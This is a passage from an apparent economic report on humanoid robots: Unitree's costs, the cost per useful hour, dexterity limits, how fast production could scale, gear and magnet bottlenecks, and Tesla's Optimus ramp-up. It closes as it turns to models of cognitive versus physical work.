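The average price of Unitree's humanoid robots fell by 72% from 2023 to 2025, but the production cost fell by only 16%. About 97% of the price drop came out of Unitree's profit on each robot. The 2023 figures are a poor starting point because they cover five robots, sold when almost no other company offered humanoids. Between 2024 and 2025, the price fell by 36% and the cost by 23%.

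Part of this fall reflects a move to smaller robots. Unitree's first humanoid, the H1, is full-size. The G1, launched in 2024, is mid-sized and cheaper to make, and it soon became the company's main model. If an H1 cost $21,000 to make and a G1 cost $8,000, a drop in the H1's share of sales from 26% to 6% would lower the average cost from $11,400 to $8,800. That would match the actual fall without either model getting cheaper.

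Unitree's finance chief, Wang Feng, also credited cheaper production and purchasing for the company's falling costs, according to *宇树科技 IPO路演* (郑, 2026), a newspaper account of its online meeting with investors. Unitree's four-legged robots offer some support for this. Their average production cost fell by 39% between 2023 and 2025, almost twice as much as their price did, although sales also shifted towards a cheaper consumer model.

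Goldman Sachs estimated in early 2024 that the cost of making a humanoid had fallen by about 40% in a year, to between $30,000 and $150,000. That range is so wide that a shift towards cheaper models could account for the whole fall.

### List prices, parts costs and targets

Yicai's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives a starting price of about $12,000 for the G1 and $4,300 for the R1 Air, a more compact model. Comparable robots from outside China cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000. Unitree's average selling price was about twice the G1's starting price, so many buyers must have chosen better-equipped versions or full-size robots.

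The consulting firm Bain & Company expects the parts for one humanoid to cost $10,000 to $20,000 by 2035, down from $40,000 to $50,000 in 2025, according to *Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025). *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), from the consulting firm Roland Berger, forecasts both prices and parts costs for 2035, for a full-size robot and a smaller one. Tesla has not set a price for its Optimus robot, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, gave a target in 2024, saying it would eventually cost $20,000 to $30,000.

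| Robot | Kind of figure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree R1 Air | Starting list price | $4,300 |
| Unitree G1 | Starting list price | $12,000 |
| Comparable models from outside China | Price | $30,000 to over $130,000 |
| Humanoid in 2025 (Bain) | Parts cost | $40,000–50,000 |
| Humanoid in 2035 (Bain) | Forecast parts cost | $10,000–20,000 |
| Full-size humanoid in 2035 | Forecast price | $20,000–30,000 |
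| Full-size humanoid in 2035 | Forecast parts cost | $11,000 |
| Small humanoid in 2035 | Forecast price | $8,000–10,000 |
| Small humanoid in 2035 | Forecast parts cost | $3,900 |
| Tesla Optimus | Target price | $20,000–30,000 |

In Roland Berger's forecast, the small robot's parts cost 65% less than the full-size robot's in the same year. Size probably explains much of the difference between Unitree's production cost of about $9,000 and Bain's figure of $40,000 or more for parts, since most of Unitree's robots are small.

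Given these prices, the $100,000 starting point in Todd's forecast looks high for a small Chinese humanoid, although it is within the range for models from elsewhere. But small models may not be the ones that replace workers. Roland Berger expects small humanoids to do simple automation and service tasks, and full-size ones to do complex industrial work.

### Which parts cost the most

Actuators, the units that move a robot's joints, are the most expensive part of a humanoid. Each combines an electric motor with gears, electronics and sensors. The motors spin fast but with little force, so a joint that lifts an arm or supports the body needs precise gears to trade speed for strength. A humanoid has 25 to 35 actuators, and manufacturers still buy most of these parts in small, custom batches. Roland Berger forecasts that the parts for a full-size robot will cost $11,000 in 2035, including $4,000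 for the body's actuators and $1,400 for the hands, together about half the total.

Bain instead emphasizes planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, and sensors that measure force and twisting in every direction. Together they make up about 40% of the production cost, and Bain expects their prices to fall by 70 to 80% as more companies start to make them. On a robot with $45,000 of parts, a 75% cut would save $13,500. To reach Bain's overall forecast of a 60 to 70% fall, everything else would also have to get at least 50% cheaper. As a precedent, Bain cites the parts cost of electric and hybrid cars, which fell by 50 to 60% in ten years.

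Unitree designs its own motors, gears and sensors, which 郑 describes as the key to controlling its costs. Even so, materials and bought-in parts made up 82% of the company's production costs in 2025, and direct labour only 8%. Replacing every worker on Unitree's assembly lines would therefore cut the cost of its robots by less than a tenth, unless its suppliers automated too. Memory chips, one of these inputs, rose sharply in price in early 2026, according to the prospectus.

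### The cost of a useful hour

A company deciding whether to buy a humanoid needs to compare the cost of the work it does with the cost of paying a person to do the same work. A simple formula is

cost per useful hour = (P / H + M + E + S) / r

where P is the price of the robot and H is the number of hours it works before it wears out. M, E and S are the hourly costs of maintenance, energy and supervision. The last term, r, is the robot's output as a share of a person's, so a robot that takes twice as long as a person has an r of 0.5.

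The table shows an optimistic and a pessimistic case. The inputs are illustrative assumptions, including energy at $0.10 an hour in both cases and supervisor pay of $30 an hour.

| Input | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Working life | 20,000 hours | 5,000 hours |
| Maintenance per hour | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Supervision | One person per 20 robots ($1.50) | One person per 2 robots ($15) |
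| Output relative to a person | 100% | 40% |
| **Cost per useful hour** | **$3.35** | **$75.25** |

In the pessimistic case, the robot costs $10 an hour to buy, $5 to maintain, $0.10 to power and $15 to supervise, or $30.10 in total. Because it does only 40% of a person's work, an hour's worth of human output costs about $75, two and a half times as much as hiring a worker who costs $30 an hour.

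Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Input changed | Optimistic case, with the pessimistic value | Pessimistic case, with the optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4.60 | $62.75 |
| Working life | $7.10 | $56.50 |
| Maintenance | $7.85 | $64.00 |
| Supervision | $16.85 | $41.50 |
| Output relative to a person | $8.38 | $30.10 |

Halving the price of the pessimistic robot saves $12.50 per useful hour, while bringing it up to human speed saves $45. Even if the robot were free, using it would still cost $50.25 per useful hour, compared with $30 for the worker. These figures may understate the importance of price, because it differs by only a factor of two between the cases. But in the optimistic case, even a $130,000 robot would cost only $8.60 per useful hour, about half as much as a $25,000 robot that needs one supervisor for every two machines. Price matters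 far more if the robot wears out quickly.

Supervision costs so much because people have to deal with failures. Suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour, and each failure takes someone five minutes to fix. At a 90% success rate, the robot fails six times an hour and takes up half of a person's time, which matches the pessimistic assumption of one supervisor for two robots. At 99%, it takes up three minutes an hour, so one person can supervise 20 robots. At 99.9%, one person could supervise 200. A robot with a 90% success rate may therefore look impressive in a demonstration but be too expensive to use. The formula also leaves out the cost of damaged goods and stopped production lines.

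Roland Berger projects that a humanoid robot will cost about $2 an hour to operate, far below a worker's wage in rich countries. A $25,000 robot would have to work 12,500 hours for its purchase price to average $2 an hour, before maintenance, power or supervision. That is about three years of two shifts a day, five days a week. Robotic hands currently last less than a year in heavy use, so the buyer would have to replace them several times in that period. If a pair costs $5,000 and lasts 2,000 hours, the hands alone cost $2.50 an hour.

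Battery life also limits how much work humanoids can do. They now run for two to eight hours on a charge, and Roland Berger gives 16 hours as the industry's target for 2028. Fast charging takes 30 to 60 minutes and wears the battery out sooner. If a robot runs for two hours and then charges for one, a company needs three robots to keep two at work.

Low output per robot also makes explosive growth harder to reach. In the growth model described in the first section, giving each AI worker a $24,000 humanoid in addition to its computing would raise the saving rate required for 30% growth from about 20% to about 39%. If a humanoid did 40% of a person's work, each AI worker would need two and a half of them, and the required rate would be about 62%. The rate would be higher if humanoids wore out faster than other equipment.

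### Where humanoids work now

Unitree's customers fit the earlier finding that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* identifies universities and research institutions as Unitree's main humanoid customers. Unitree's robots have danced and performed martial arts on China's televised Spring Festival gala. The company lists research, software development, teaching, performances and customer-facing services as its humanoids' main uses, but not factory work. It also warns investors that demand for robot rentals may cool.

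Unitree has tested its AI models in its own factory, but it still relied mainly on contract workers for assembly in 2025. It paid about 68 million yuan ($9.7 million) for them, up from 19 million the year before. That was about 2,400 yuan per robot sold, including four-legged robots, compared with 2,500 yuan in 2024. Humanoids made up a larger share of sales in 2025 and may take longer to assemble, which could hide some improvement. Still, there is no sign in these figures that robots had begun to replace assembly workers.

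Other makers' sales are harder to interpret. The American companies Figure and Agility each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, according to Gasgoo, and Tesla had not sold Optimus to the public by March 2026. UBTECH, a Chinese company that sells to industry, schools and logistics firms, increased its humanoid revenue from about 35 million yuan in 2024 (2.7% of its total revenue) to about 820 million yuan, or $117 million, in 2025 (41.1%). These sales show that customers want humanoids, but they don't measure how much work the robots do. Another Chinese maker, Leju, lists data collection among the uses of its products, which suggests that some buyers want robots mainly to record training data.

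Roland Berger estimates that only dozens of humanoids are in actual deployment, although manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Even if all 16,000 had worked full shifts at 40% of a person's pace, they would have done the work of only 6,400 people.

The humanoid robots working in factories and warehouses mostly do simple jobs, such as taking parts from a shelf, loading them into a machine or carrying boxes between storage areas. Wheeled carriers and robot arms with cameras can already do many of these jobs, so a humanoid often adds little. Roland Berger thinks customers run humanoid pilots mainly to learn about the technology, while robot makers want the data. It advises makers to place 10 to 50 robots at a time and to choose sites for the variety of data they offer, even if the robots are less productive there. The number of robots in these pilots is therefore a poor guide to how much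 labour they save.

Humanoids would add more value in jobs where the parts or the work keep changing. In Roland Berger's sequence, the next step is kitting (collecting the different parts a worker needs for one assembly job) and loading oddly shaped parts into machines. Handling cables, hoses and fabric comes later because they bend unpredictably. The last stage is assembling a whole machine over ten minutes or more, which would require a robot to read the plans, find the parts and carry out many steps in order. A humanoid could be worth buying before it masters the hardest jobs if it could load machines on one shift and work in the warehouse on the next.

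Safety rules could remove some of this flexibility. Existing standards cover robots in fenced areas and cobots with predictable movements, but a humanoid can walk around, pick up different tools and lose its balance. Roland Berger expects new international standards to take at least two to three years. Until then, some companies may keep humanoids away from people, and would then have to pay for some of the fences and separate work areas that humanoids are supposed to make unnecessary.

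### Why hands lag behind reasoning

Humanoid robots have improved much faster at running and acrobatics than at handling objects. Unitree's H1 ran at 10 metres per second in 2026, close to an elite sprinter's speed, and the smaller G1 can do side flips. Running depends mostly on the robot's own body and the ground, which engineers can simulate fairly well. Handling objects is less predictable because a bag, a cable and a greasy bolt all respond differently to the same grip.

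A shortage of training data is one reason why robots' handling of objects has improved more slowly than AI reasoning. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text. Robots need recordings that pair what a robot saw and felt with how it moved, and no comparable collection exists. Companies have to create this data by having people steer robots or demonstrate tasks, and they tend not to share it. Simulation helps, but skills learned in a simulator often work less well on real objects.

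Cost alone probably does not explain the shortage of demonstrations. With operators paid $30 an hour, a million hours would cost $30 million in wages, a small sum next to the roughly $10 billion investors have put into humanoids. Collecting varied demonstrations is harder, and a million hours of people moving the same boxes in the same warehouse would teach a robot little about folding clothes or fitting hoses.

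Robots also have a worse sense of touch than people. A person can find a key in a pocket by touch or feel that a screw is cross-threaded, but most robots rely heavily on cameras, and a hand often blocks the camera's view at the moment of contact. Roland Berger estimates that human-level touch would take more than 100 sensors per hand, and the robot would have to process all their signals in real time. More sensors make the hand more expensive and add parts that can break.

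Rare failures take a long time to find and correct. As a rule of thumb, a robot needs about 3,000 successes in a row before its maker can be confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 60 tasks an hour, that takes 50 hours. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 attempts would take about 300,000 successes in a row, or 5,000 hours, and the maker may have to start again after changing the software. A language model can often check and correct its answer before anyone uses it, but a robot can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

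Developers are trying to bring some of AI's progress in reasoning to robots through new control models. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces movements. World-model systems also predict how the surroundings will respond to a movement. Unitree released an open-source model of each kind, one in September 2025 and the other in January 2026. Many developers combine a slower model that plans the task with a faster one that controls the joints, since a robot has to correct its grip within a few thousandths of a second.

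Unitree had not used its general-purpose models widely in its products by the end of 2025, and says the whole industry is still testing such models. It spent only about 21 million yuan ($3 million) on its main general-purpose model that year, out of 145 million yuan on all research. It plans to spend about 2 billion yuan from the share sale on AI models, nearly half of the total it plans to raise, which suggests it thinks better models are what is lacking.

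Roland Berger concludes that robots are approaching human performance on tasks in controlled settings but need another five to ten years to reach it on open-ended tasks. It estimates that software and the industry's other supporting systems are three to five years behind the hardware. These estimates rest largely on interviews with people in the industry, many of whom have a stake in the answer.

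The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, is more sceptical. In a 2025 essay, he argued that today's humanoids will not become dexterous by learning mainly from videos of people at work, because video leaves out the sense of touch that human hands depend on. If he is right, companies will need better sensors and new ways to record what hands feel, as well as better software. Hardware usually takes longer to improve than software.

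Others expect software to make up for simple hardware. Denain and Rivière point to Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company whose robots have done high-precision tasks with only simple grippers. They also think the jobs most likely to create demand soon, in logistics, warehousing and light manufacturing, do not need hands as capable as a person's. Simple grippers would also make robots cheaper to maintain, since complex hands wear out quickly.

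Both views can be right about different jobs. A gripper may be enough to move boxes and load machines, while routing cables through a car door may need fingers that can feel. But if simple grippers are good enough for most jobs, many buyers may not need a humanoid. A pair of arms on wheels could do the same work on a flat factory floor, without the cost of legs or the risk of falling over.

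## How fast could robot production be scaled up?

In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate that if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, manufacturers could probably make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. Todd had earlier suggested about a billion a year within five years if car makers converted their plants. The estimates differ mostly in their assumptions about how many robots a car plant could make, where the precision parts would come from, and whether people or AI would run the expansion.

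### Output and doubling times

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how long output would take to double at the 2022–2025 growth rate.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

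Eight years looks too short a doubling time for robot arms. Annual installations reported by the IFR grew by 2.9% a year from 2022 to 2025, and at that rate they would take about 24 years to double. Eight years is closer to the doubling time of the number of robots in use.

If all these trends continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids and 593 million wheeled robots by 2031. These must be cumulative production totals, because yearly output of wheeled robots would reach only about 108 million by then if it doubled every 3.5 years. Denain and Rivière find the forecast for wheeled robots plausible but not the one for humanoids. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far want humanoids for research or marketing. However, makers have had too few orders to justify highly automated production lines,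 so they still have obvious ways to expand.

Output in 2026 has nearly kept up with the trend. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts humanoid shipments in the first half of the year at more than 22,000. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports the same firm's third-quarter figure of more than 16,000, which brings the nine-month total to about 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

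Other counts also show output growing fast, but the totals differ a lot. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports another research firm's count of 19,100 for the first half of 2026, while a Chinese industry alliance claims more than 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026).

Little of this growth comes from companies that need labour. Counterpoint Research found that entertainment, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of humanoids in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that deal with the public in places such as parks and shops. Demand for entertainment robots could level off long before demand for robots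 that do useful work, so the current trend is a poor guide to how factories would respond if robots became able to replace workers.

### What happened when demand jumped

For a better guide, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. They compared annual output growth before and after demand jumped. The last column shows the growth rate after the jump divided by the rate before it.

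| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
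| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The estimated speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 comes from the cases judged most comparable, which range from Soviet tanks to American fighter planes. This range excludes synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing and took four years to become an industry even with heavy government spending. It also excludes drones, although they are the closest thing in the table to a robot. The drone figure covers the whole world and probably hides much faster growth in Ukraine, where production began in small workshops. Output of these drones has passed two million a year.

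Output of four-legged robots now grows about 2.3-fold a year. Multiplying that by the speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 gives growth of 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so output would double every five to seven months instead of every ten. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for four-legged robots and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots.

For humanoids, they assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, which would bring output to about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. That looks reasonable so far. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of about 64,000, which at that pace would reach roughly 230,000 by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime speed-up would then raise output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

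The top of that range is hard to believe. Growing from 200,000 to 30 million in three years requires 5.3-fold growth every year, faster than any product in the table. The bottom of the range requires 3.7-fold growth, a rate that American tank makers exceeded. The high figure comes from applying a wartime speed-up to a product that is already growing unusually fast.

The wartime comparison may be too cautious in some ways. Robots that could replace a large share of manual workers might be worth more to buyers than any weapon in the table, which would give investors strong reason to pay for new factories. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and they guaranteed to buy the output. Weapons production collapsed once the orders stopped. A gear maker deciding whether to build a plant for humanoid parts has no such guarantee. *Turning humanoid supply chain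 constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, describes the result. Suppliers won't invest in dedicated lines while volumes are low, and volumes stay low while parts are expensive.

### Building the factories

The time it takes to build new factories sets a minimum delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12 months there. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although a company can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. Ford converted its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, from combustion to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

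The number of factories needed depends on how many robots each square foot can produce. Denain and Rivière start from Agility's RoboFab factory, which has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assume it could actually make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the 0.1 cars per square foot that car factories make. At 0.09 robots per square foot, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, as much as 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000 people.

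These estimates rest on a target that Agility is far from reaching. RoboFab now makes between 150 and 500 robots a year. At 500 a year for each 70,000 square feet, making 10 million robots a year would take about 1.4 billion square feet. Output is probably low because of a lack of orders more than a lack of space, so the space needed should be much closer to the lower figure. The staffing estimate is also uncertain. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same ratio, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000. That is well under 1% of China's factory workforce, so finding people is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least in China.

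### Gears, screws and sensors

Factories also need parts, and a few humanoid parts come from small industries. Denain and Rivière estimated how many humanoids the world could build each year if all existing makers of a given part sold their whole output to humanoid makers.

| Part | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|
| Planetary gears | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal gears | 500,000 |
| Strain wave gears | 1,000,000 |
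| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution position sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,500,000 |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are not in the table because the world already makes enough of them for a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in robot production. The world makes about seven billion cameras a year.

Precision gears are the tightest limit. Manufacturers make about three million planetary gears a year, and each humanoid in the study needs six, mostly for joints that carry heavy loads. They also make about two million cycloidal gears a year, and each humanoid needs four. Each supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. The real limit is lower because other machines, including industrial robots, already use these gears. Four-legged robots also need planetary gears,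 so they would compete with humanoids for them.

Better hands would further limit how many robots could be built. According to McKinsey, Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its hands. If each of those 50 needed a strain wave gear, a humanoid would use about 62 gears instead of 12, and the world's current output of these gears would be enough for fewer than 200,000 robots. Robots with simple grippers would avoid this problem.

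McKinsey also expects bottlenecks in gears, especially strain wave gears. Few companies make them, and new capacity needs special tools and a long approval process, while cycloidal gears already have wide industrial uses and are easier to make in volume. McKinsey considers planetary roller screws an even more acute risk, though Denain and Rivière's ceiling for them is three times as high as for planetary gears. Denain and Rivière compare today's output with what humanoids need, whereas McKinsey assesses how hard it would be to make more. For a rapid expansion, the growth rate of output probably matters more than its starting level.

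Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about growth in gear output. Gear makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not the nanometres of computer chips, and need no clean rooms. Chinese companies have begun to invest heavily and accept lower margins than the established Japanese makers. On current plans, gear output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. If demand surged, a 10- to 30-fold increase might be possible, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

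### How many robots by 2030

Because of these limits, the estimate for humanoids is lower than the 10 to 30 million that the wartime cases suggest. If demand jumps at the end of 2027, companies will spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of production at full speed. The figures below are yearly rates reached at the end of 2030, so total production in 2030 would be lower.

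| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Needs unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million or more |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drones could grow sooner because workshops can assemble them before anyone builds large factories.

Market forecasts for humanoids are much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 for China alone, excluding robots that makers keep for their own use. Even the "clearly achievable" range is three to six times IDC's figure. The figures are compatible because IDC predicts actual shipments, while Denain and Rivière estimate what factories could produce if robots suddenly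 became far more useful. If that never happens, or happens in 2032, their numbers for 2030 do not apply.

### A billion robots a year from car plants

Todd estimates that converted car factories could make about a billion humanoid robots a year. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. If the factories were half as efficient at making robots as cars, by weight, they could make about 840 million humanoids a year at about 80 kg each, which Todd rounds up to a billion. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, since American car companies switched to making planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War.

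Todd expects production to grow much more slowly without car plants. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 doublings, or 17 years if output doubles every year, as Tesla's car production did in many years. Todd treats 30% annual growth, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound. At that rate, reaching a billion robots a year would take 44 years.

Todd differs most from Denain and Rivière on how many robots a car plant could make. Todd's arithmetic gives about nine robots for each car. On Denain and Rivière's figures, a square foot of factory makes about as many humanoids as cars, so converting every car plant in the world would produce only about 80 million robots a year. Weight is probably a poor measure of the work needed to build a robot. A humanoid weighs about a twentieth as much as a car, but it has dozens of actuators to make, fit and test. Still,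 Denain and Rivière's figure for humanoids per square foot comes from one small factory that is barely running, and large plants might do much better.

Parts are a bigger problem for Todd's figure than floor space. A billion humanoids a year would need about 2,000 times the current output of planetary and cycloidal gears. Converting car plants, which have presses, paint shops and assembly lines, would not supply those gears. Todd said that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might become the bottleneck.

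Some readers replied to Todd that people would still want cars, so companies would not convert every plant. Todd answered that converting half would still give 500 million robots a year, which is true but doesn't solve the problem with gears. Others pointed out that a robot has far more motors and joints than a car and so needs more machine time, and Todd accepted that this could halve the output.

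Another worry, that a billion robots would need ten times the world's lithium production, looks exaggerated. Todd estimates that Optimus uses about 0.3 kW, so it would need a battery of about 2.4 kWh to work for eight hours. A billion of those batteries would hold 2.4 billion kWh, slightly more than the two billion kWh of batteries the world now makes each year. Battery makers would have to roughly double their output, a large expansion but an ordinary one for the industry.

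The speed of the increase is harder to defend. To go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years, output has to grow tenfold every year. Todd noted that wartime aircraft production fell short of this rate, though one reader thought it had come close early on. In Denain and Rivière's table, synthetic rubber production grew fastest, at 4.65-fold a year. At that rate, the increase in robot output would take seven and a half years. At the rate of American fighter plane production, it would take about eleven.

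Denain and Rivière's scenario would still fall short of Todd's if it were given the same five years. If output reached 5 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then grew fourfold in each of the next two years, it would be 80 to 160 million by the end of 2032, at most a sixth of Todd's billion.

The last difference between the estimates is who directs the work. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary engineers and managers throughout. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than historical cases, and one reader thought a billion robots a year might be possible about a year after such AI arrived. AI could design production lines, find suppliers and solve quality problems faster than people do, but gear makers would still have to wait for gear-cutting machines to be built before they could expand. The largest gains would probably come only once robots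 could build the factories, a step that Todd expects and Denain and Rivière leave out.

### Rare-earth magnets

Materials matter much more for Todd's figure than for Denain and Rivière's. The motors in a humanoid need strong permanent magnets, which contain neodymium and praseodymium, two of the 17 metals known as rare earths. Argus, a commodity news service, cites industry estimates of 3.5 to 4 kg of magnets per robot, only part of which is rare earth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The robot boom has a magnet problem* uses a figure of 0.92 kg of the two metals per robot, so 10 million humanoids a year would need about 9 million kg, roughly a tenth of 2024 world sales. They would also need about 12% of the supply of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. For 1.4 million robots, that share would be 1.7%.

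Mines and refineries could therefore supply Denain and Rivière's range, though the upper end would take effort. A billion humanoids would need more than ten times the neodymium and praseodymium sold in 2024 and about twelve times the supply of heavy rare earths. Engineers could design motors that use less of these metals, but the robots would probably be heavier or weaker.

Politics could make magnets scarce much sooner, at least outside China. According to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, China mines about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refines more than 90% and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026)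 explains. China announced much broader controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after trade talks with the United States. In November 2026, Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reported that China had extended the suspension by only two months. The licence requirement for the seven metals remains in force.

Western robot makers are exposed to magnet shortages. If magnet makers outside China use about 5% of the world's neodymium and praseodymium, they use roughly 4.4 million kg a year. One factory making a million humanoids a year would need about a fifth of that, and would compete for it with makers of electric cars and wind turbines. McKinsey notes that Elon Musk has said magnet supply affected Optimus production.

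The controls are more likely to determine where companies build robots than how many the world makes. Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and they can buy their magnets in China.

### Makers' targets and what they have built

Tesla is now running a small version of Todd's experiment. It stopped making Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026 and began building an Optimus line in their place. On 21 October, Musk said that "early production" had started and that most of a line able to make a million robots a year was in place (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). That was about five and a half months after the last car, slightly less than the 6 to 10 months Denain and Rivière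 give for refitting a plant.

Reaching full speed is taking much longer. Musk told investors that the line would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach its planned rate, and in December put large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026). That would be about a year and a half after the last car was built. Ford's plant switched from one kind of car to another and could draw on an industry that already made the parts. Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", so the company has had to create one or make the parts itself.

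Production at Tesla's Fremont factory has run into the same weak points that the component studies identified. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report that output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. It also describes fragile hands, misaligned parts on the assembly line and suppliers that could not maintain quality as volumes grew. Tesla keeps most of the robots for testing, training and data collection. Managers want to make more than 1,000 a week by the end of 2026 and about 20,000 a week eventually.

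If Tesla reaches a million robots a year, Todd's view of car plants will look more plausible. The old line could make about 100,000 cars a year, so that would be ten robots for every car, close to the nine that Todd's arithmetic implies. At several hundred robots a week, the plant makes about 15,000 to 25,000 a year, or roughly one for every five cars the old line could make.

Tesla's record is a reason to doubt ambitious production targets. According to Electrek, Musk promised 10,000 Optimus robots in 2025 and admitted in January 2026 that none were doing useful work. By Omdia's count, Tesla shipped a few hundred robots at most in 2025. Other Western makers also have large targets and small output so far, while the Chinese company UBTECH raised its target during the year.

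| Maker | Target | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 1 million a year at Fremont | Several hundred a week in August 2026 |
| 1X | 10,000 a year, then over 100,000 a year by the end of 2027 | – |
| Figure | Suppliers able to support 100,000 robots within four years | Over 350 of its latest model |
| Agility | 10,000 a year at RoboFab | 150–500 a year |
| UBTECH | 5,000 in 2026, raised from 2,000–3,000 | About 1,000 in the first half of 2026 |

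The 1X figures come from Humanoid.guide's *1X details NEO humanoid robot factory as output targets rise*, and Figure's supply target comes from The Robot Report. Figure also says it went from making one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. At one an hour, a line would make almost 9,000 robots a year running around the clock, or about 2,000 working one shift.

The largest Chinese makers have moved furthest beyond pilot production. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had made 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Unitree shipped more than 7,000 in the same period. Many of these are small machines for shows, shops and laboratories, and are easier to build than full-size factory robots.

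If Tesla and 1X both hit their targets around the end of 2027, they would be making about 1.1 million humanoids a year. That is more than five times what Denain and Rivière expect the whole world to be making by then, and more than twice what the world's current output of planetary gears could support. Tesla makes many of its own parts, so the limit on gear supply does not apply to it directly, but it would have to build more gear-making capacity than the world has today in about a year.

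## Why would physical work hold back growth if thinking were automated?

Making most things takes both cognitive and physical work, and a lot more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. If each earns half of all income, unlimited free cognitive work might only double output. It could raise output sixteenfold if cognitive work can replace physical work much more easily than most of the evidence suggests. Either gain would come only once. For explosive growth to last, machines would have to do the physical work too, or the people doing it would have to become far more productive.

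### The most that thinking can add

Economists often describe the problem with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. With cognitive work C and physical work P, a standard version is

Y = [α C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α) P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

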